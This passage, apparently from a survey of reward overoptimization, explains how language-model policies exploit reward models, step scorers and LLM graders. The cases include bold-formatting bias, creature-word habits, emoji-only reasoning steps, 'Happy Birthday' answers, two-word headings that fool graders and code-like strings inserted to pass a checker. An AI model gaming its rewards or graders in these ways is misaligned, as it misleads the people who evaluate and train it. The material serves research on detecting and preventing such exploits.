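The starting model almost never used bold type, which limited what offline DPO could learn. Iterative DPO and PPO could build on each small increase, as in the feedback loop that spread errors through the translation models. Best-of-n selection had a weaker effect. With the same reward model but another starting model, it raised the share of answers with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9%.

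The win rates also went up, so these policies had improved by at least one measure. The benchmark corrects for length, but its judge, GPT-4, preferred bold type in 89.5% of the test pairs. On school mathematics, where format matters less, the scores moved from 76.9% to between 73.6% and 80.5%. A bulleted answer can also be easier to read. None of this makes the outputs degenerate, and the figures don't show whether formatting would grow without limit, because they count every answer that contains bold type or a list, regardless of the amount.

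Deleting all formatted answers from the comparisons is a poor remedy. In a later experiment, this removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. A better remedy was to train a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and use only the quality score. With some adjustments for rare formats, this reduced the preferences for formatted answers from about 90% to 50.5% for bold type and 53% for lists, with little loss of accuracy.

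### Goblins in ChatGPT

A verbal habit can also reach a released product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

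The instruction that defined the personality was partly the cause, because it asked for playful language. But OpenAI also compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI did not say what kind of scorer produced this reward, so it is uncertain whether the scorer was a reward model in the strict sense.

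The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the prompts where the reward applied. As mentions increased in training with the Nerdy instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this to some of the rewarded outputs later being used as examples in ordinary supervised training, which strengthened the habit. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons appeared too often for the same reason.

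OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them. The fault became visible only across many answers, as with the word "galactic" in the stories written by Baldo and colleagues' policy. The audit compared outputs that mentioned a creature with outputs that didn't, so it shows that mentioning goblins raised the reward, but not that each additional mention raised it further.

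## Repeated and empty steps in mathematical reasoning

A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution to a mathematics problem, because a single score for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. Given the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, the model estimates whether the reasoning so far is correct. A simple program divides the solution into steps beforehand, often at blank lines.

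Training labels come either from people or from automatic trials. For the public dataset PRM800K, annotators judged individual steps in solutions by GPT-4. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used the automatic method. A language model finishes the solution eight times from the end of a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. This rule is generous, since a step has a 57% chance of being labelled correct even if each attempt succeeds only 10% of the time. An empty step such as "Let us continue" passes about as easily as the step before it, because it doesn't make the right answer harder to reach. Such labels can teach a scorer to detect errors but not steps that contribute nothing.

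Many mathematics problems have a known answer, so a program can also check the final result and give a fixed reward if it is right. This check is useful to compare with the step scores because it is not learned. If the step scores rise while fewer answers pass the check, the policy is overoptimizing the scorer.

### How the combining rule sets the direction of failure

A rule must combine the step scores into one number before an optimizer can use them. The table shows the results of three common rules when every step in a solution scores 0.9.

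| Number of steps | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.00003 | 0.9 |

If the step scores are added, the best solution has as many steps as the token limit allows. If they are multiplied, it has one step. The minimum score is the same for any number of steps. The sum and the product lead to these opposite extremes even though the scorer is the same and never gives a step more than 0.9. The sum grows because it has more terms, not because a network extrapolates beyond its training data. Capping the network's output, as normalization does, therefore limits each step's score but not the sum.

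Whether the sum favours long or short solutions also depends on where the zero point lies. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking when the reward scores whole responses, but when step scores are summed, the constant is added once per step. If every step scores 0.9, subtracting 1 from each score makes ten steps total −1 and a hundred steps total −10, so the sum now favours short solutions. The product also favours short solutions, because its logarithm is a sum of terms that are never positive. Each further step that scores 0.9 lowers the logarithm by about 0.105.

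Scoring a solution by its minimum step score is neutral to length only if all the step scores are equal. If the scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1, the expected minimum is 0.90 for one step, 0.85 for three and 0.82 for nine, so this rule also slightly favours short solutions.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another weakness of summing step scores, which is that a few high-scoring steps can make up for a wrong one. For example, two steps scored 0.9 total 1.8, and adding a wrong step scored 0.1 raises the total to 1.9. If the solution were scored by its lowest step instead, the wrong step would reduce its score from 0.9 to 0.1.

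### Steps that consist of one word or an emoji

Gao, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. The reward was the sum of the step scores plus a bonus for correct final answers. The scorer started from the same model. During training, solutions grew longer and contained more and more steps, many of them very short.

One problem was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The trained policy began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although they contain no mathematics. Later steps, each an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing", scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution scored 146.42. No step can score above 1 and a correct answer adds at most 5, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

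Two faults contributed to this total. The first was that the scorer gave the empty outline at the start almost the highest possible score. The second was that the scores were summed. The scorer was roughly right to give the emoji and the single words low scores, but those scores were still positive, so each one raised the total. The ellipses in Pang and colleagues' translations multiplied for a similar reason.

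To check this, Gao, Xu and colleagues edited correct solutions by hand, either adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end or repeating a step in the middle. Both changes raised the total score far above that of the original solution. They then tried two common remedies for length, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the total by the number of steps. The penalty did not stop the total from rising in either case, and both remedies failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough. Copies of a high-scoring step can raise the average. For example, scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 average 0.82, but with ten more copies of the last step the average is 0.92.

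Two other changes stopped the growth. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for step k = min( rₖ − η, 0 ).

A good step then earns nothing and a poor one costs something, so extra steps can never raise the total. The second, called Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one's:

reward for step k = rₖ − rₖ₊₁.

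The last step gets no step reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. Suppose a solution has four steps, and the first three score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The total always equals the first step's score, however many steps follow, because each later score is added once and subtracted once.

The table gives the share of problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, that the model solved when it always chose its most probable next token.

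| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct final answers only | 30.6% |
| Final answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answers and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Final answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answers, Clip and Delta together | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training problems, because the policy later became much worse. The two changes removed the harm but improved little on the answer check alone. On five stronger models, training with both changes changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.7 percentage points compared with training on final answers only.

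### Plans without calculations, and "Happy Birthday"

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that summing step scores can also fail without repetition. They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a scorer trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With summed scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

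The policy had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use. The last step described adding the results to get the final value, but the response never gave a number.

In one nine-step solution from the training run, the first three steps planned the work and scored between 0.75 and 0.99, while several of the later calculations were wrong and scored below zero. Under the usual rule, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones, so the first planning step received 2.54 and one of the wrong calculations received −1.24. The update therefore made planning more likely and calculation less likely, although the solution as a whole had failed.

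Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. A step now gets the lowest score among itself and all later steps, and anything after the worst step gets nothing. To approximate this without rewriting the training code, they changed each score to

rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

where a small T puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. In the nine-step example, every step now received negative credit, with the largest reduction at the first error. The 7-billion-parameter model stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and its best version averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on final answers alone.

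At about training step 270, the step reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had begun to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This happened in every run that relied on the step scorer alone. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the scorer judging each step only from the text up to that point, so the score cannot account for the fact that nothing follows. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error and would do no harm at the start of a longer solution. Using the minimum step score probably added to the problem, since a response with one harmless step has no later step that could lower the score.

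The most effective remedy was to check the final answer for a tenth of the problems, about 800. Training with the minimum rule was then stable, and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of that rise came from a single benchmark, where accuracy went from 60% to 82.5%, so the evidence is stronger for improved stability than for improved skill. The summed version collapsed at step 25 with or without the answer checks.

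In another variant, the policy wrote its whole response as one step. Reinforcement learning usually compares each response's reward with a baseline taken from other responses to the same problem. Cheng and colleagues used the average step reward as the baseline and subtracted it once for every step, so if two responses had equal total reward, the one with more steps had more subtracted. The policy stopped writing blank lines, which the program used to divide the text, so the program found only one step. In one example, the policy worked through a triangle problem in a single long block and reached √545, although the correct answer is 30. Applying the baseline per token instead of per step prevented this.

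A fixed rule can have the same effect. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) penalized correct solutions for having more steps than necessary. The model first shortened its solutions as intended, then began merging several steps into one paragraph. The paper dealt with this by ending training once the outputs stopped getting shorter. The penalty was a simple count, so the merging did not depend on any neural network's errors.

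### Measuring repetition under different scorers

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, compared several scorers in otherwise similar training runs and measured how repetitive the text became. Their measure counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or punctuation marks:

repetition-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams).

The repeat score is the larger of repetition-2 and repetition-3, calculated after a program removes formulas and code. A four-word phrase repeated 25 times contains 99 two-word sequences but only four different ones, so repetition-2 is 1 − 4/99, or 0.96. Good text also scores above zero, because common word pairs recur in any long passage.

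The policy in these runs was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Two of the scorers were an ordinary process reward model and PQM, which learns to rank the steps of a solution against one another. For both, the reward was the sum of the step scores. In both runs it climbed quickly, the responses became very long, the repeat score came close to its maximum of 1, and accuracy fell.

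One printed response begins a sensible solution about an arithmetic sequence, starts over, repeats a heading about the first nine terms, and ends in lines containing only "Let" or "Let9". Another, to a problem about how many residents of a town own four kinds of object, sets up the problem and then repeats an instruction to find the maximum and minimum of an unrelated function.

The alternative that Zhang, Shan and colleagues propose, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), is a version of the product rule. The scorer estimates hₜ, the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole solution is right is then

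S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − hₜ). The rewards add up to log S. Since none of them can be positive, repeating a step can never raise the total.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

| Training reward | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
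| Process reward model, summed | 71.6 | 32.5 | 10.0 |
| PQM, summed | 72.0 | 34.3 | 13.3 |
| Minimum rule of Cheng and colleagues | 76.0 | 36.7 | 26.6 |
| CRM | 77.8 | 39.3 | 43.3 |
| Correct final answers only | 76.2 | 38.0 | 30.0 |

Cheng and colleagues measured 71.8% on MATH-500 for the same model before any training, so it seems to have learned almost nothing from training on the sum of the two scorers. CRM did slightly better than the answer check on two benchmarks and solved four more problems on the third. Its policy did not fall into loops.

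It is less obvious why CRM did not drive the policy to very short answers, since each added step can only lower a product of probabilities. The penalty for a step depends on the error probability the scorer assigns to it. Ten steps with an error probability of 0.1 each carry a total penalty of 1.05, but ten with a probability of 0.001 carry only 0.01. CRM's training raises S for solutions that end in the right answer and lowers it for those that don't. If the scorer learns this well, sound steps carry almost no penalty, and an answer that never addresses the problem carries a large one.

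Taking logarithms is not enough by itself. When the researchers applied them to the scores of the ordinary process reward model and of PQM, the policies switched from very long responses to very short ones, as the arithmetic predicts. Both solved 71.4% of MATH-500. The prediction failed in another test, where they kept the CRM scorer but used 1 − hₜ as the reward for each step. These rewards are positive, so a sum should favour long solutions, yet the responses again became very short. Something besides the total reward evidently affects length. Cheng and colleagues' one-step solutions show that the choice of baseline can also matter, but it is unclear whether it did here.

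### Beam search against a step scorer

Search can exploit a step scorer without training the policy. Snell, Lee and colleagues showed this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S* and 500 problems from MATH. They first tried a scorer trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspect this happened because the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset differed too much from PaLM 2's. They trained a second scorer on automatic trials with PaLM 2 itself to estimate the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer.

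Their beam search extends and ranks whole steps instead of single tokens, for up to 40 rounds. They ranked finished solutions by the score of the last step alone, which worked better than using the product or minimum of all the step scores.

Beam search solved more problems than best-of-n when given few samples, but often solved fewer when given many. Its accuracy on the easier problems fell as the number of samples grew to 256, while on moderately hard ones it kept its advantage. A more powerful version, which looked several steps ahead before scoring, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

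Some of the solutions ended in repetitive steps with little information, while others had only one or two steps. The rule for combining step scores cannot explain either result, because it uses the last step's score, which does not depend on how many steps came before. The scorer's own errors are probably the cause. Restating a finished answer keeps the estimated chance of success high, and a very short solution may score well because it contains little that the scorer could mark as wrong.

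*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) attributes the harm from wide beams to overestimation. If all candidate steps are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of four candidates is overrated by 0.10 on average, and the highest-scoring of 256 by 0.28. On easy problems most candidates are sound, so a wider search mainly selects for errors in the scores. On harder problems the candidates differ more in quality, so a wider search can find better steps.

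Snell and colleagues dealt with repeated and empty steps by changing the search rather than the reward. They estimated each problem's difficulty and chose the method that worked best at that level. With 16 samples per problem, this nearly matched best-of-n with 64 samples.

### Odd text that no scorer favoured

Strange text can also spread through training without scoring higher than normal text. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on both answer checks and scores for reasoning steps, with the step scores doubled. Up to training step 360, none of the responses that passed the answer check was highly repetitive. At training step 361, some long, looping responses passed because their final answers were right. Training collapsed by step 365, after which the policy wrote loops that often ran to the token limit, and accuracy and rewards fell sharply.

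The fall in reward means that these loops did not maximize the step score. They spread because the answer check rewards every token of a response that ends correctly, including the useless ones. The researchers tried giving repetitive responses no reward, but this hardly helped because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, and their repetition detector detected only identical strings.

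Other kinds of odd text could survive training in a similar way. A check on the final answer gives the same reward whether or not the working contains a burst of random tokens. If such bursts are equally common in right and wrong solutions, the updates that strengthen and weaken them roughly cancel out. A KL penalty could pull the policy back towards the starting model's cleaner text, but some developers train without one. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer et al., 2026), for example, describes training Zyphra's small reasoning model on mathematics, puzzles and code with no KL penalty in the reward. Testing whether a reward favours a burst of random tokens would require deleting the burst and scoring the solution again.

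In one case, training against a reward reduced the accuracy lost to strange characters in a model's output. Gao, Xu and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct tended to produce such characters when they sampled its answers at random instead of always taking the most probable token. The model solved 83.3% of MATH problems with the most probable tokens but only 52.8% with random sampling. After further training that rewarded only correct final answers, accuracy with random sampling rose to 80.0%.

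## Language models used as graders

A general language model can supply a reward without further training. The developer writes a prompt that contains the question, the policy's response, and either a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as whether a story has a coherent plot. The model writes a verdict, and a program turns it into a number. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, study the simplest form, in which the grader writes YES if the response's final answer matches the reference and NO if it doesn't, and the policy receives a reward of 1 or 0.

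Developers use language models as graders because a correct answer can take many forms that a fixed rule misses. On one public test of grading answers, a rule-based program was right 67% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was right 94% of the time. A grader's verdict also means the same thing for every question, unlike a reward model's score.

### Ties at the maximum

A reward model's score can take almost any value, so two different responses rarely get the same one, and a degenerate output has to score higher than every good answer to be the maximum. Under a yes/no grader it only has to be accepted, because all accepted responses get the same maximum reward of 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the accepted responses to a prompt into correct answers and accepted errors. The expected reward is the probability that the policy produces a response in either group, so it doesn't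 depend on how the policy divides its responses between them. Rubrics give finer scores, but ties remain common. For example, thirteen equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only 14 different scores.

In theory, a KL penalty breaks these ties in favour of the responses the starting model was more likely to write. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of every accepted response by the same factor, e^(1/β), so accepted responses to a question keep their original proportions. If the starting model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and writes an accepted error 0.01% of the time, the best policy still writes the correct answer 3,000 times as often as the error.

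But the tie holds only for one question at a time. A phrase that the grader accepts regardless of the question earns the reward on almost all of them, and no policy answers every question correctly. Suppose a policy solves 60% of the questions, and the grader accepts some stock phrase for 90% of them. Always writing the phrase raises the average reward from 0.6 to 0.9. If the phrase is the starting model's entire response one time in a million, the switch gives a divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. With β at 0.01, the penalty is 0.14, less than half of the 0.3 gain.

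### A collapse to a two-word heading

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes verbosity and flattery as the ways policies exploit language-model graders. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The policy's responses instead shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

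The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases, its whole response was the same two-word heading, meant to introduce a thought process. Nearly all the other responses were single sentences saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The grader accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

These outputs are degenerate because any reader would reject them, but they are close to ordinary text. Many normal solutions begin with such a heading, so the policy only had to stop early. The polite phrases that scored well with a step scorer contained no errors for it to find, whereas this grader had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to compare the output with it.

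### How often different graders accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of graders on ten content-free responses, which were either punctuation marks or opening phrases in four languages. They paired each response with questions from five test sets, three of them mathematical. The table shows each grader's average acceptance rate for these responses and its highest rate for any one response on any one test set. The last column shows how well each grader agreed with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

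| Grader | Average accepted | Highest | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | Not reported |
| General-Verifier (specialized grader) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
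| The same, with 20,000 added rejections | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to these errors. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. It also accepted them much more often than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did.

One possible reason for these errors is that a large model solves the problem itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and outputs YES without properly checking the response. Zhao and colleagues tested this by leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the grader received only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition problems. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this explanation accounts for at most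 part of the errors.

If graders err for this reason, the mistake comes from how they carry out an instruction, not from continuing a trend too far. The effect of small changes in wording is also evidence against a smooth trend. GPT-4o accepted a one-word heading on 40% of the school problems, but on only 8% when the heading began with "The".

Asking the grader to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

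### Retraining the grader

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose. They had a language model write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it NO. A typical example consists only of a statement that one needs to find the median and the average. They added these examples to 160,000 existing graded answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test responses was among the new examples, so the grader had learned something more general than to reject specific phrases.

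Most of the improvement came before this step, however. Training on the 160,000 graded answers alone had lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, although the prompts also differed. The added rejections helped most in the worst cases.

Zhao and colleagues do not report training a policy against the new grader. Ten fixed responses are a weaker test than a training run, because a policy in training can try anything it has some chance of writing, and if one empty phrase no longer earns a reward, it may find another.

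### Which accepted error a policy finds

When several errors score as high as the correct answer, the grader alone does not determine which one a policy will settle on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that this depends on two rates: how often the starting policy writes an error and how often the grader accepts it. They multiply these rates by the number of responses in each training step to get the error's *exposure*, the expected number of times it is rewarded per step. With 256 responses per step, a phrase that makes up 4% of them and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1, while one that makes up 0.3% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7.

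The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, against seven graders, using the grader's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. The 14 kinds of empty answer they tracked were too rare to matter at first, appearing 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they mixed such answers into the policy's earlier fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% and 4%.

An empty answer took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first empty answer to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The one that the grader accepted most often came first in only six. In six further runs with only two kinds of empty answer, the researchers chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two rates predicted different winners, and exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six.

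When no one planted empty answers, none spread within 300 steps, so the experiment explains the order in which policies find errors better than it shows how common these failures are. Zhao and colleagues planted none, so their larger starting model must have stopped after a heading often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

Empty answers took over only on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares eight responses to the same problem. If the grader accepts a share q of them, each accepted response receives a weight of

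√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ).

Early in training, the graders that proved vulnerable accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems, which gives each accepted response a weight of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives a weight of 0.7. An accepted error therefore counts for much more on problems where honest attempts usually fail.

A more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. One grader in the study was a fine-tuned version of another and judged ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted one of the empty answers on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in only one. Fine-tuning, which Zhao and colleagues used to remove this weakness, can also introduce it.

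Among newer graders, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone punctuation mark on 84.7% of problems, but accepted each other kind of degenerate output on at most 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems. Lyu and colleagues did not train against it because they expected no exploitation.

### Stray symbols in otherwise normal stories

Grading against a rubric led to a milder defect in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader, apparently in both the baseline and their own method. In the baseline, the grader gave each story a single score between 0 and 1 based on a rubric of 13 criteria. In their method, it compared the eight stories written for a prompt in pairs, on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it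 won. Training started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, with half of the total weight on the newest.

With the fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the starting model's stories did not steadily improve. When scores are near the maximum, ties become a problem again. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward, so if all eight stories score 0.95, the policy learns nothing. If one scores 0.90 because of a grading error, that error determines the update. Comparing the stories with each other keeps the average at one half however good they become.

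The researchers used a public tool to measure repeated word sequences, with lower scores being better. The starting model scored 11.51, the policy trained on the fixed rubric 13.58 and the policy trained with their method 7.52. They also found what they call non-English tokens in some of the baseline policy's stories. In the example they print, a string of underscores, a plus sign and a hash appears where a reader would expect the number of years a reporter has covered small-town oddities. The surrounding sentences are ordinary prose.

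This is weak evidence that the grader favoured the symbols. Motwani and colleagues print one example, do not count how many stories have the defect, and do not report the story's score with the string removed. They report an 18% rise in repetition without a margin of error. They give no repetition scores for the partial versions of their method, so the comparisons, the gradual rubric or both could have lowered the figure. Three professional annotators preferred the new method's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, but they did not judge the baseline's. The grader may simply not have penalised the symbols, since none of the 13 criteria mentions stray characters or repeated phrases, although one asks for clear prose.

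A separate test provides better evidence of overoptimization. The researchers trained each policy on a single criterion, and performance on that criterion kept improving while overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

The two kinds of grading probably explain why one policy stopped writing answers and the other kept writing stories. When the grader checks only whether an answer matches a reference, a heading that gets a YES on its own earns the reward, and the rest of the response is unnecessary. A heading can hardly satisfy 13 criteria about plot, characters and dialogue, so the story policy had to keep producing most of a story and could go wrong only where the criteria were loose. The stray symbols in its output probably passed because of the story around them.

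Inserted text can also change the grader's verdict. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test environment for software agents, describes reinforcement learning with a checker that relied partly on a language model as a grader. In search tasks that called for a single action at the end, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code-like strings into that action, which led the grader to pass wrong results.

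Such growth can occur even with a yes/no reward, because a policy can still gain by making a YES more likely. If the chance of a mistaken YES rises with complexity, the extrapolation argument predicts this kind of escalation. But the paper gives no acceptance rates for simpler and more complex strings, so the policy may equally have moved from one accidental success to the next. The researchers stopped the behaviour by adding a check on the text's style.

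## Exhaustive and gradient-guided search over token strings

Direct search can find high-scoring text that a policy would almost never write. Christian and colleagues used ten public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

### The highest-scoring single tokens

The smallest of the ten models scored the token LOVE highest, at 4.562, and the next different word was felicity, at 4.469. The table lists the six highest-ranked words for this model and two others from the same developer, leaving out repeats that differ only in capitals, punctuation or a leading space.

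| Reward model | Highest-scoring answers, in order |
|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, built on Gemma 2 | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope, bliss |
| 3 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.2 | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination, opportunity |
| 8 billion parameters, built on Llama 3 | love, a control token, subjective, life, exists, .Nullable |

Most of these are reasonable answers. Even "sonder" is a real word. The writer John Koenig coined it in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

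Reward models train mostly on whole answers, so a one-word reply is unusual input, and nearly all the tokens in a vocabulary are bad replies to this question. Yet the smallest model's score for LOVE is about 7 standard deviations above its average over the tokens that all ten models share. If the scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 128,000 would be only about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The model therefore gives a few apt words much higher scores than the rest, beyond what chance variation among meaningless tokens would explain.

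The 8-billion-parameter model is less reliable. Its second-highest-scoring answer is a control token that marks the end of a text, which a reader would see as a blank reply. Its top twenty also include the code fragments .Nullable, .fromLTRB and InterruptedException. Degenerate outputs can therefore score near the maximum even when the answer is one token long.

### Differences between models and between questions

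The models' lowest-scoring answers differed more than their highest-scoring ones. The 2-billion-parameter model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the 3-billion-parameter model gave most of its lowest scores to code fragments. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, probably because such words often appear in the rejected answers in the training comparisons.

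To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. They had the models score each of 7,530 of these items as a candidate for the greatest ever. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.55 between pairs of models, or agreement on about 78% of item pairs, and 0.29 between a model and the website's visitors, or agreement on about 65%.

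Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but the 8-billion-parameter model from the table ranked "Sports bra" first. The items were fewer than 8,000 ordinary phrases, so an accidental high score does not require gibberish or an enormous number of candidates.

The models gave similar scores when the question asked for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest". When it asked for the worst thing, words with negative meanings scored higher, as they should, but the ranking did not simply reverse. Some answers scored well on both questions, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder". The first two are defensible replies to either question. But when Christian and colleagues added each token's scores on the two questions, "Belgium" came fifth for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Belgium" resembles the hotel sentence that BLEURT scored high whatever the reference translation was.

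Frequent words tended to score higher than rare ones. The association was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this. After Christian and colleagues controlled for positive and negative meaning, the association remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that the preference comes from the pretrained language model underlying each reward model. This bias favours familiar text, contrary to what the extrapolation argument predicts.

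### Longer answers from gradient-guided search

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues applied Greedy Coordinate Gradient to the 2-billion-parameter model. The search starts from a given string, such as a row of x's, and repeatedly replaces tokens while keeping the number of tokens fixed.

For the one-word question, the search over answers of up to three tokens found "** LIFE.", which scored 9.445, and "** LOVE **", which scored 9.047. Adding double asterisks, which mark bold type in chat answers, to LOVE raised its score by about 4.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size means a 99% chance that a person would prefer the version with asterisks.

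The researchers then removed the words "in one word" and asked what the best thing ever is. A search starting from a row of about 20 x's reached a score of 9.680 with "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A search starting from a sensible statement that the question is subjective reached 9.336 with another ungrammatical string. One result for the worst thing ever ended with "This famous response WINS!" and scored 7.523.

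These garbled strings combine elements that might earn approval in a normal answer, such as a mention of love, bold type, a friendly closing and praise for the answer itself. Searches for the lowest score mostly ended in code fragments, with scores as low as −16.969. The reward model therefore gives low scores to some kinds of nonsense, but it seems to reward appealing elements even when they don't form a sentence.

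The highest-scoring single tokens are sensible and the highest-scoring longer strings are odd, partly because a single word cannot be ungrammatical and partly because there are far more long strings to search. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰⁸ strings of 20 tokens. If their scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 22 standard deviations above the average, compared with fewer than 5 for single tokens. Similar strings have similar scores, so the real difference is smaller, but a search over longer strings can still find many more scoring errors.

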